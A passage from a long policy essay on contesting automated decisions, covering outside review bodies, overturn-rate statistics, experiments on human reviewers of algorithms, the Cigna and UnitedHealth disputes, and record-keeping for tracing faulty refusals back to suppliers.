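The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay raised the opposite concern. They called the proposed rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade their responsibilities. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified at the hearing that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

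The dispute is partly about what applicants should be told before they ask for a review. Under the October draft, a deployer would have to name its sources of personal data, including individual data brokers. The Chamber wants deployers to name only categories, such as public records, because tracing every source may be infeasible for a firm with many suppliers. For the applicant in the example, the broker's name is the most useful fact. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who also commented on the draft, makes a related point in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant who is told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but can check the file if told that it showed four months of experience when the job required twelve. Thornhill also asked for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered. Without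 some such record, neither the applicant nor the attorney general could tell whether the review was real.

None of this will have much force at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks, technology firms and other businesses complained at the October hearing about the short time to comply. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final, and SIFMA asked for no enforcement before 2028. The attorney general's office has kept the 1 January start date but said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust.

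A lawsuit delays enforcement further. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the constitutionality of Colorado's earlier AI law, and the US Department of Justice joined on its side. The legislature replaced that law in May, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued at the parties' joint request, already covered any replacement passed in the same session. It bars the attorney general from enforcing the act or opening an investigation over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. If the attorney general adopts them on the last permitted day, xAI can wait until 29 January, and the court will then need time to decide.

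If an employer or lender turns down a Coloradan in January, that person can ask for a review under the act. But only the attorney general can enforce this right, and if the firm ignores the request, nobody will ever be able to penalise it under the act.

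## The case for an outside body

Under the laws described so far, the person who reviews a decision usually works for the organisation that made it. Even a careful, well-trained reviewer at the benefits agency has colleagues who would rather not hear about their mistakes and a director whose budget gains from every refusal. Under an old legal principle, nobody should be the judge in their own case. On this view, the agency can still recheck its own refusals, but somebody else must have the final power to order a reconsideration. That could be a tribunal, an ombudsman, a regulator or an independent reviewer.

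In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) bases the case for an outside body on what makes people accept power over them. Even an accurate system can seem arbitrary to the people it affects if they can't challenge it. Abiri wants private firms to have a separate internal appeals unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The outside reviewers need guaranteed access to the records, the firm mustn't be able to decide which cases they hear, and successful challenges should lead to changes in the rules. Abiri warns that without these conditions, an appeal is only for show. The argument draws on research into why people accept decisions that go against them, so it doesn't establish that outside reviewers make fewer mistakes.

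### Hearings about a computer's decision

An outside reviewer may be independent of the agency and still trust its computer too much. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron pointed out that American courts disqualify hearing officers for personal or financial ties to a case, but not for a tendency to believe software. She wrote that the guarantee of an impartial reviewer "may be illusory" as a result.

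Citron gives the example of Colorado's benefits system, which included a question about whether food stamp applicants were "beggars", although no federal or state policy called for it. A programmer or an official had in effect written a new rule. The system also kept no record of the rules it applied in each case, so a hearing officer would have struggled to tell whether a refusal resulted from a wrong fact or a wrong rule.

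An expert could examine the code, but under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault in the benefits agency's software, and the applicant's claim is worth $10,000. A court that looks only at this case will probably not require the examination. But if the fault causes even a tenth of the agency's 12,000 wrong refusals a year, finding it costs about $42 per wrong refusal, counting only the first year. Citron argues that courts should count these later cases, because repeating a software repair costs almost nothing.

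Most of Citron's remedies would improve existing hearings and don't require a new outside body. Agencies would keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each decision, train hearing officers in how computers go wrong, and require them to explain in writing how much they relied on the computer.

### External review of health insurance refusals

In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 gives most people with private health insurance a right to external review. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a scan because its software rated the scan medically unnecessary. The patient normally appeals to the insurer first and, if that fails, has four months to request an external review. The case goes to an independent review organisation, a firm that hires clinicians for this work. The insurer must send the firm the documents behind the refusal, and the reviewer considers the case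 afresh. If the firm reverses the refusal, the insurer must pay for the scan.

Under the federal rules, the review firm can also reverse a refusal simply because the insurer didn't send its documents on time, which gives the insurer a good reason to cooperate.

The insurer pays for the outside review, which might tempt a review firm to favour the insurer. Health plans that choose their own review firms must therefore rotate cases among at least three, and can't reward them for upholding refusals. The right to outside review mainly covers refusals that involve medical judgement, so a patient whose policy plainly excludes a scan usually can't use it.

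### Tribunals and ombudsmen

British benefits tribunals do similar work for public decisions. Someone who loses a claim usually has to ask the department to look again, and then has a month to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department. The department must hand over its evidence. The tribunal can replace the refusal with its own decision, so a judge who believed the applicant's dismissal letter could allow the claim.

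An ombudsman investigates how an institution treated somebody. In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman handles complaints about councils. It can demand documents and question witnesses much as a court can, and it can recommend an apology, a payment or a change in procedure. It normally turns away people who could have gone to a tribunal, so it is more useful to someone whose evidence a council lost than to someone who disagrees with its decision.

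Councils don't have to follow the ombudsman's recommendations, but they almost always do. A council that refuses may have to publish a statement about it in a local newspaper, and its elected members then have to defend the refusal to voters.

### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

Social media platforms remove posts and suspend accounts in enormous numbers, largely by software. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge these decisions, as well as decisions to leave up something they reported, before an independent dispute body. National regulators certify these bodies, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* lists independence and expertise among the conditions in Ireland.

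*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified bodies, all currently free to users. The platform pays for each case, win or lose. The platform must deal with the body in good faith but doesn't have to carry out the ruling.

Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who complained in December 2025 to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Ireland. The centre obtained the photo and checked it against the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner. The nipples were blurred, as the rules required, so the centre recommended restoring the photo for adults. Meta did so in March 2026.

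Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), and about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March, it had decided about 10,300 of those (83%), taking 65 days on average. But in 72% of its decisions, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

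Most of the default rulings are about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 disputes over suspensions were eligible, but the centre received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content. When they don't provide it, the centre rules for the user without seeing the evidence, and the platform can ignore the ruling. An American insurer that withholds its file, by contrast, may have to pay the claim.

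User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, an article by Eder, Russo and colleagues at User Rights and the consultancy Tremau, compares several bodies' results. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, including default rulings, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review.

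Figures on whether platforms obey are patchier. User Rights measures how often platforms end up treating content as it thinks they should. The rate was 64.9% overall, close to 90% at TikTok and around 13% on Meta's platforms. This measure overstates how often platforms obey, because it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform from the start. Users who complained about Meta got what they wanted less than 7% of the time.

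Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't receive consistent data on what platforms do with its rulings. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that, up to August 2025, Meta had carried out around half of the centre's decisions that it responded to. The overall rate could be much lower, since a platform that ignores a ruling may not reply. The centre later made more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three campaign groups, mostly about hate speech, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

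The mechanisms differ most in their power to obtain evidence and enforce a result.

| | US external review | British benefits tribunal | English council ombudsman | EU dispute bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case | Patients, mainly after refusals that involve medical judgement | People who were refused a benefit | People harmed by a council's poor administration | Users in the EU who dispute a platform's decision on content or accounts |
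| Cost to that person | Nothing, or up to $25 in some states | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing at present |
| Time to apply | Four months | Usually one month | Usually 12 months | Depends on the body; six months for removed content at Appeals Centre Europe |
| Time to decide | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | 90 days, or up to 180 if highly complex |
| Access to evidence | The insurer must send its file | The department must send its evidence | Can compel documents and witnesses | Depends on the platform's cooperation |
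| Binding on the institution | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Why overturn rates are not error rates

People choose which decisions to dispute, and someone who knows they broke the rules will often not dispute the decision. We therefore can't conclude that platforms get 59% of all their decisions wrong.

Suppose that appeals come from 10% of the 1,000 people the benefits agency wrongly refuses each month, but from only 0.5% of the 19,000 it correctly refuses. A tribunal that never makes mistakes will hear 195 appeals and overturn 100 of them, or 51%, although only 5% of the agency's refusals are wrong. If 2% of the correctly refused people appealed instead, the tribunal would hear 480 appeals and the overturn rate would drop to 21%, even though the agency's decisions were no better or worse than before.

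Organised complaints affect the rate too. Roughly a third of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed came from the three campaign groups, which look for content they think breaks the rules, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68% of those cases. For suspended accounts, the overturn rate was 35%. Counting default rulings would distort the figures even more, raising the centre's overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%. Those rulings may reflect how well a platform keeps its records, but they don't show whether its decision was right.

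A high overturn rate shows that many of the people who complained had a good case. But to estimate how often the whole system is wrong, somebody would have to recheck a random sample of all its decisions, including those that nobody disputed.

### What an outside body cannot do

Very few people go to an outside body. Maynard analysed the largest platforms' official reports and found that the platforms disclosing outcomes decided 45.3 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025. They reversed their original decision at least in part in 17.7 million cases, and about 27.6 million complaints failed completely. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, received 24,000 disputes in a whole year. Many of the failed complaints were presumably hopeless or trivial, but users often don't know that the outside bodies exist. Platforms have to tell them, and the centre complains that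 platforms have made no progress in doing so clearly.

Free and binding review doesn't solve this problem by itself. Patients rarely appeal when a private insurer refuses advance approval for treatment, although most Medicare Advantage appeals succeed. People who are ill or short of money may be the least able to spend weeks on an appeal.

The lack of binding force is harder to judge. English councils follow recommendations they could legally reject, while Meta seems to ignore most of the rulings it loses. Binding force therefore matters most when an institution has little to fear from refusing. But according to Sullivan and colleagues, the EU made the rulings non-binding because experts and policymakers feared that binding ones would let private bodies take over the work of courts.

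An outside body can also reverse a decision much more easily than it can fix the system that made it. In March 2026 the non-profit group Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist comments posted on Instagram during or after a Champions League match. The centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but it decides disputes one at a time, and its rulings don't include general observations about policy. Tribunal rulings can be just as narrow, and Australia's Robodebt scheme kept raising debts after tribunal members had ruled against it. Ombudsmen can go further and recommend a change in procedure, but they depend on the institution to make it.

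### Whether the prospect of review changes conduct

Supporters of outside review reply that it mostly helps people whose cases never reach it. If staff at the benefits agency know that a tribunal may examine any refusal, they have a reason to check the applicant's job before sending the letter. An outside body could then improve thousands of decisions while hearing only a few hundred appeals.

The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, with and without an outside dispute process. According to Sullivan and colleagues, the possibility of outside review made the platforms' own decisions more accurate. But the rulings in the game were binding, and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won. The platform paid for the dispute only when it lost, so accurate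 decisions saved it money.

The EU's system works differently. The law lets dispute bodies charge users a small fee, but users can choose between bodies and prefer a free one. The Hungarian body charged about €10 until March 2026, when a rule change made it free. The platform pays whether it wins or loses, so defending a correct decision costs it as much as defending a wrong one. Sullivan and colleagues are right that the experiment didn't test this arrangement, though they work with an association of platforms that would like to pay for fewer disputes.

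Eder and colleagues argue that platforms still have a financial reason to improve their decisions, because better decisions should lead to fewer disputes. But a platform can also keep disputes down by not telling users about the outside bodies, which weakens this incentive. Bringing back a user fee would discourage weak complaints, but also some good ones. The law could instead charge platforms more for the cases they lose and keep the process free for users.

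There is some evidence that an outside complaint can prompt an institution to reconsider its decision. In 35.8% of the cases that User Rights completed, the platform reversed its decision before the body had to rule. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Another dispute body reported 16 such reversals in 165 cases. These figures cover only people who complained, so they don't show that platforms now make fewer mistakes to begin with.

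The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found that the system works but needs clearer law and more good-faith cooperation to be effective. On 4 December the Commission began collecting evidence to evaluate the whole Digital Services Act, including the dispute bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). To find out whether outside review deters mistakes, the Commission would need to know how accurate platforms' ordinary decisions were before and after the bodies opened.

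## Whether human reviewers change wrong decisions

The legal tests of human review mostly concern whether a reviewer could change a decision. The case for relying on reviewers depends on whether they actually change the wrong decisions, which is an empirical question.

The override rate, which is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change, limits how many mistakes they can have corrected. Suppose the benefits agency has reviewers check all 20,000 refusals before the letters go out, and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. If the reviewers change 1% of all the refusals, they make 200 changes. Even if every change is right, they correct only 20% of the mistakes, and 800 people still get a wrong refusal.

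An agency can calculate this limit from its own logs and a rough estimate of its error rate, without knowing which refusals were wrong. But the limit can only show that reviewers are missing mistakes. Reviewers who overturned 200 refusals at random would also have an override rate of 1%, but they would correct only about 10 wrong refusals and pay 190 people who weren't entitled to the money. A rate of 10% wouldn't prove much either. Judging reviewers requires knowing how many wrong decisions they correct and how many right ones they overturn.

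### Experiments on reviewers

Psychologists call it automation bias when people go along with a computer even though other evidence contradicts it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is distrusting a computer that would have done better than you.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants read a prediction of how well teachers would perform, which conflicted with other evidence about the same teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. However, this comparison only measures whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Someone who follows bad advice from either source shows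 no automation bias by this measure, even though the teacher still gets the wrong result.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants didn't show it, but they took part shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert, in which case their alertness might fade.

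For an experiment in the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany whose work involves hiring or lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

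About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals still followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

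Yet these people judged the applicants themselves instead of rubber-stamping the model's output. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. Reviewers can therefore overrule a system constantly and still fail to correct its bias, if their reasons for overruling it are unrelated to its faults. In this experiment, people overruled the model partly because of their own preferences about applicants.

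The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They asked for better guidance on when to override the software, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Caseworkers who confirm refusals but never hear about the appeals lack similar feedback.

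The experiment put the reviewers at a disadvantage. They saw exactly the same facts about each applicant as the model did, so they could not find evidence it lacked, like the dismissal letter.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Staff also have the caller's account, which the score doesn't use. For a time, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes in a real job, although they didn't catch all of them. The paper also cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure seemed to increase over-reliance on software,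 while having to answer to other people seemed to reduce it.

### A trial with citations and a checklist

The most favourable recent result comes from a trial of software that helps people review default judgments. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, and in Los Angeles only 6% of people sued over debts respond. The court is supposed to check that the debt collector's papers are in order. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the collector sued in time. It recommends an answer for each and shows the supporting passage in the case file.

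Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and had up to 10 minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate than those without it (a gain of 5.3 percentage points) and took 25.9% less time on each requirement. The largest gains came where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. Accuracy on whether the collector sued in time rose from 78% to 88%.

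Accuracy includes approving sound requests as well as catching bad ones. In 18 reviews where the collector had asked for too much, unaided students caught the problem in 11 and aided students in 17. In another 11 where the court should have refused a judgment altogether, the figures were 8 and 9, so the evidence that the assistant helps people catch the most serious defects is a difference of one review.

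The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But on the requirements it got wrong, students without it tended to do slightly better than those who had it, which means its advice led some of them away from a correct answer. Worledge and colleagues found that these losses were smaller than the gains from good advice.

Most of the improvement in the trial came from the software, which weakens the trial's support for human review. Students using the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six requirements and two points less accurate on the seventh. These differences weren't statistically significant. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and a current model would probably leave the students fewer mistakes to catch. Each remaining mistake would matter as much to the person it affected, but reviewers who rarely see mistakes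 may stop looking for them.

The students did have a quick way to check each recommendation. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who sees only a score of 83 out of 100 has nothing to check. If the system also noted that the score relies on a job record dated 14 months ago and attached the record, the caseworker could compare it with the dismissal letter in seconds. Worledge and colleagues point out that explanations of how a model reasoned can make people trust wrong answers more, while evidence that lets them verify an answer seems to help.

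### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Court staff have less time than the students did. The Los Angeles court receives as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Unaided students in the trial rejected most cases with such defects.

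The court's attorneys checked documents that debt collectors filed, so automation bias can't explain the result. They had legal training, and the judges they work for had full authority to say no. But they lacked time and didn't have the explicit checklist that the students had. A benefits agency could meet most of the legal tests of review and still get the same result.

Software companies now have the same problem, because AI can write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 code changes proposed between January 2024 and April 2026 at a mid-sized company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

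The share of changes with a substantive human review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50%. There were 3.1 times as many changes but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes a month without comment as before, but still commented on only about three. If reviewers had kept commenting at their old rate, the growth in changes would have cut the share with a substantive review from 39% to about 19%, close to the actual figure. The company used automated reviewers to make up for the shortfall, and by the end they checked 84% of changes.

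A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and had nothing to add. He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality: engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, although this measure misses many defects. So the lost reviews may have done little to improve quality.

The point about reviewers' capacity probably also applies to decisions about people, because caseworkers' time is limited too. The reassuring part applies less well. Bad code often breaks something, and the colleagues who depend on it complain and can undo it. A wrong refusal causes no such disruption at the agency, the applicant may not appeal, and the agency's figures will look as good as before. The company also set the standards for its own product, whereas the applicant had no say in how carefully the agency would read the file. The study covers one company that is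 unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other workplaces might add reviewers or slow down.

### Cigna and UnitedHealth

Two disputes about American health insurers concern reviewers who had the authority to change a decision but allegedly couldn't use it in practice.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna used a system called PxDx to identify claims in which the diagnosis wasn't one it accepted for the treatment. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches. According to the investigation, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At the same speed, one caseworker could confirm the benefits agency's monthly refusals in less than a day.

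Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that doesn't use AI and speeds up payment for routine, fairly cheap procedures. It also said the process takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed some of their legal claims to continue, without ruling on whether they were true. But Cigna's defence doesn't show that the doctors' review is useful. 1.2 seconds is too short to notice a matching rule's mistakes, and the doctor's signature adds nothing if the rule is reliable enough to refuse claims alone.

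UnitedHealth, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, allegedly pressured employees to follow a program's predictions. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the program, nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Families of patients sued in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the prediction. According to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database, the medical news site STAT found in company documents that the target was 3% in 2022 and was tightened to 1% in 2023. One former case manager told STAT that she was fired for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

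If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement, because one per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average across many patients, a case manager could extend one stay but would have to shorten others.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It denies using the nH Predict program to make them, and says that medical directors make the decisions and the program serves only as a guide.

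No court has decided who is right. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. In March 2026 the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over documents from November 2017 onward on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay. The company must also disclose what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee nH Predict, but not the program's source code or data. The court postponed deciding whether the program determines coverage.

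The same order mentions a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That is consistent with the families' account, but a company that buys a tool to control spending may also tighten its other policies. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, found the figure of a 90% error rate circulating again in September. That figure is weaker evidence because it comes from the families' claim about how many appealed refusals were reversed, and people choose which refusals to appeal.

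The latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, was procedural. UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The families objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add the defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

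If the families prove their case, better training for reviewers would have done little good. Only the employer can help a reviewer who spots a wrong prediction but expects to be fired for overriding it. The documents about pay and discipline may be more useful than the source code would have been.

### Whether review rules make things worse

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that requiring human review can be harmful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that nearly all of them assume, without support from research, that people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

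Green's second argument is that a review rule does harm as well as wasting effort, because it gives flawed systems a legitimacy they haven't earned. An agency that couldn't defend letting a risk score refuse benefits can say that a caseworker makes the final decision. Critics of the score then have to show that the caseworkers are failing too, and when something goes wrong, the agency can blame the caseworker. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it.

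Green proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that any human review it plans will work. The public could then examine this justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. The benefits agency could no longer answer doubts about the score by pointing to its caseworkers. It would have to test whether they catch wrong refusals and, if they don't, either improve the review or defend the score without it.

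This would put the burden of proof on the institution that has the data and wants to use the system, which seems right. But a council that approves the score because of a good trial may not reconsider when the agency doubles each caseworker's load. The proposal also gives less guidance on the many systems agencies already use than on new ones. If the agency dropped its reviewers because nobody had proved they work, the applicants they do help would be worse off.

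In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of the criticism of human review. They warn that a person and a machine together may have the weaknesses of both rather than the strengths of both. But they think review can work if lawmakers specify what the human is there to do. Besides correcting errors, the purpose can be to stop a failing system, give reasons, treat the affected person with dignity, take responsibility, deliberately slow the process, or simply preserve a job.

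These purposes require different arrangements. A caseworker who is supposed to catch wrong refusals needs the dismissal letter and ten minutes to read it. One who is supposed to make applicants feel heard has to talk to them, and might do this well without changing many decisions. An agency that wants caseworkers mainly to take the blame would find it awkward to say so in writing. A vague rule lets an agency claim all of these benefits without funding the work they require.

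Naming a purpose for human review doesn't give reviewers the time or authority to achieve it. An agency could write "to correct errors" in its policy and still allow ten seconds a case. But people can then test whether the review achieves its purpose. The two positions are closer than they look, since Green would accept a review process supported by evidence. They differ most over purposes that an accuracy test can't measure. An applicant may reasonably want a person to listen even if the software makes fewer mistakes, but that is a poor reason to trust the refusals other applicants receive.

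### What evidence would settle the matter

Few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions in hiring, despite a large literature on fair algorithms (Kaya and Bogers, 2026). The results of existing experiments differ partly because reviewers were given different material. The hotline staff had information that the score lacked, the law students had passages to check, and the hiring and banking professionals had neither.

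The benefits agency could test how well its own reviewers perform. It would take a random sample of 2,000 refusals from the software before any caseworker saw them, and have an independent team decide each one from the original evidence without knowing the score or what the caseworker did. About 100 of the 2,000 would be expected to be wrong. If the caseworkers had corrected 20 of those, the true share of wrong refusals they catch would probably lie between 12% and 28%. The same sample would show how many correct refusals they had wrongly reversed. At half an hour a case, the independent review would take 1,000 hours, or about six people's work for a month. Planting cases with known answers takes less work, but shows only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant.

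That would measure how good the reviewers are but not why. To learn which conditions matter, the agency could randomly give some caseworkers ten seconds and others ten minutes, and show some of them the score only after they had reached their own view. It should also ask them to record what they think the right decision is, separately from the decision they make. If they recognise wrong refusals but confirm them anyway, the agency has the problem the families describe at UnitedHealth. More training won't fix that, though it might be needed if caseworkers don't recognise the wrong refusals, in which case giving them more authority won't help.

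Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argued that institutions should do this kind of testing and not rely on human oversight where it is found to add to harm or fail to prevent it. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which should show whether the students' results also apply to staff who have hundreds of cases and have grown used to the software.

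## Whether an institution can explain and change what its suppliers built

If the benefits agency runs such a test and finds that its caseworkers miss most of the wrong refusals, it will want to know why the software queued them. The law mostly makes the agency answer for those refusals, but much of the explanation is in its suppliers' records, and some may be held by firms the agency has never heard of, beyond the accountability horizon. To correct the system, the agency has to get that evidence and then persuade or force somebody to act on it.

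### The evidence behind one refusal

Companies that connect their software to an AI service often record only what they send and what comes back. According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, such a log omits the version of the model, the prompt (the instructions it received), any documents the software retrieved, the configuration, the thresholds and any later processing. Staff are usually involved in a decision about a person too. For the applicant whose refusal relied on an old job record, the evidence might be divided as follows.

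| Evidence | In the applicant's case | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The versions of the risk score and the language model in use that day | The scoring firm, and the language model supplier or the company behind it |
| Prompt | The instructions for summarising the file | The agency, and the supplier if it added instructions of its own |
| Retrieved documents | The job record and any pages the software pulled from the file | The broker, the scoring firm and the case software firm |
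| Configuration | Settings such as how old a job record may be | The scoring firm or the case software firm |
| Threshold | The score at which the software queues a refusal | The agency, or the supplier that set the default |
| Later processing | The rule that turned a high score into "undeclared income" | The case software firm |
| Human steps | What the caseworker opened, for how long, and what they decided | The agency |

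Suppose the agency's log shows that on 3 March it sent the applicant's details to the scoring firm and received a score of 83. The software queues a refusal at 80 or above. When the applicant appeals in June, staff send exactly the same details again, and the score is 71. Perhaps the firm changed its formula in April, or perhaps the formula is the same but the broker has since removed the old job from the records that the firm looks up for itself. The agency's log is consistent with both explanations. If the formula changed, everyone the firm scored before April may have had the same problem. If the broker's record changed, the score will still go wrong whenever a job record is out of date. Had the agency kept the version number and a copy of the job record, staff could tell in minutes which had happened.

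Even an honest supplier can cause this confusion. Providers routinely update or replace the models they host, and Piernot points out that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. The institution may be unable to rerun an old case if the provider has retired the model, and even an unchanged language model can give different summaries of the same file. So somebody has to save the evidence when the decision is made.

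None of this requires anyone to understand the formula. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that research has concentrated too much on explaining models, when the problem often lies elsewhere, such as in what people use the model for. They take English administrative law as their guide. Judges who review an official's decision generally check how the official reached it rather than whether the outcome was right. This includes checking that the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant or false. A judge could see that the job record was false without knowing how much it affected the score.

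Cobbe, Lee and Singh want organisations to keep records from the moment they decide to buy a system, including its purpose, the tests it had to pass and the terms of the contract. They think organisations often fail to keep them because nobody realises the records will matter. But they warn against recording everything, because it intrudes on people's privacy and can bury the useful facts. Their framework is a proposal, and they didn't test whether it helps anybody win an appeal or find a fault.

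### The Post Office and Fujitsu

Fujitsu, which ran the Horizon accounting system for Britain's Post Office, had unusually good records, and its contract entitled the Post Office to see them. Horizon reached branches in 2000, and the subpostmasters who managed them had to use it. It recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt, which the subpostmaster had to pay or have deducted from future income. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, so subpostmasters had to phone a helpline.

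The Post Office also prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard appeals from 42 people convicted between 2003 and 2013 and quashed 39 of the convictions. The court relied heavily on the findings of Peter Fraser, the High Court judge in a civil case brought by about 580 subpostmasters. Fraser found evidence that 22 bugs had done lasting damage to branch accounts.

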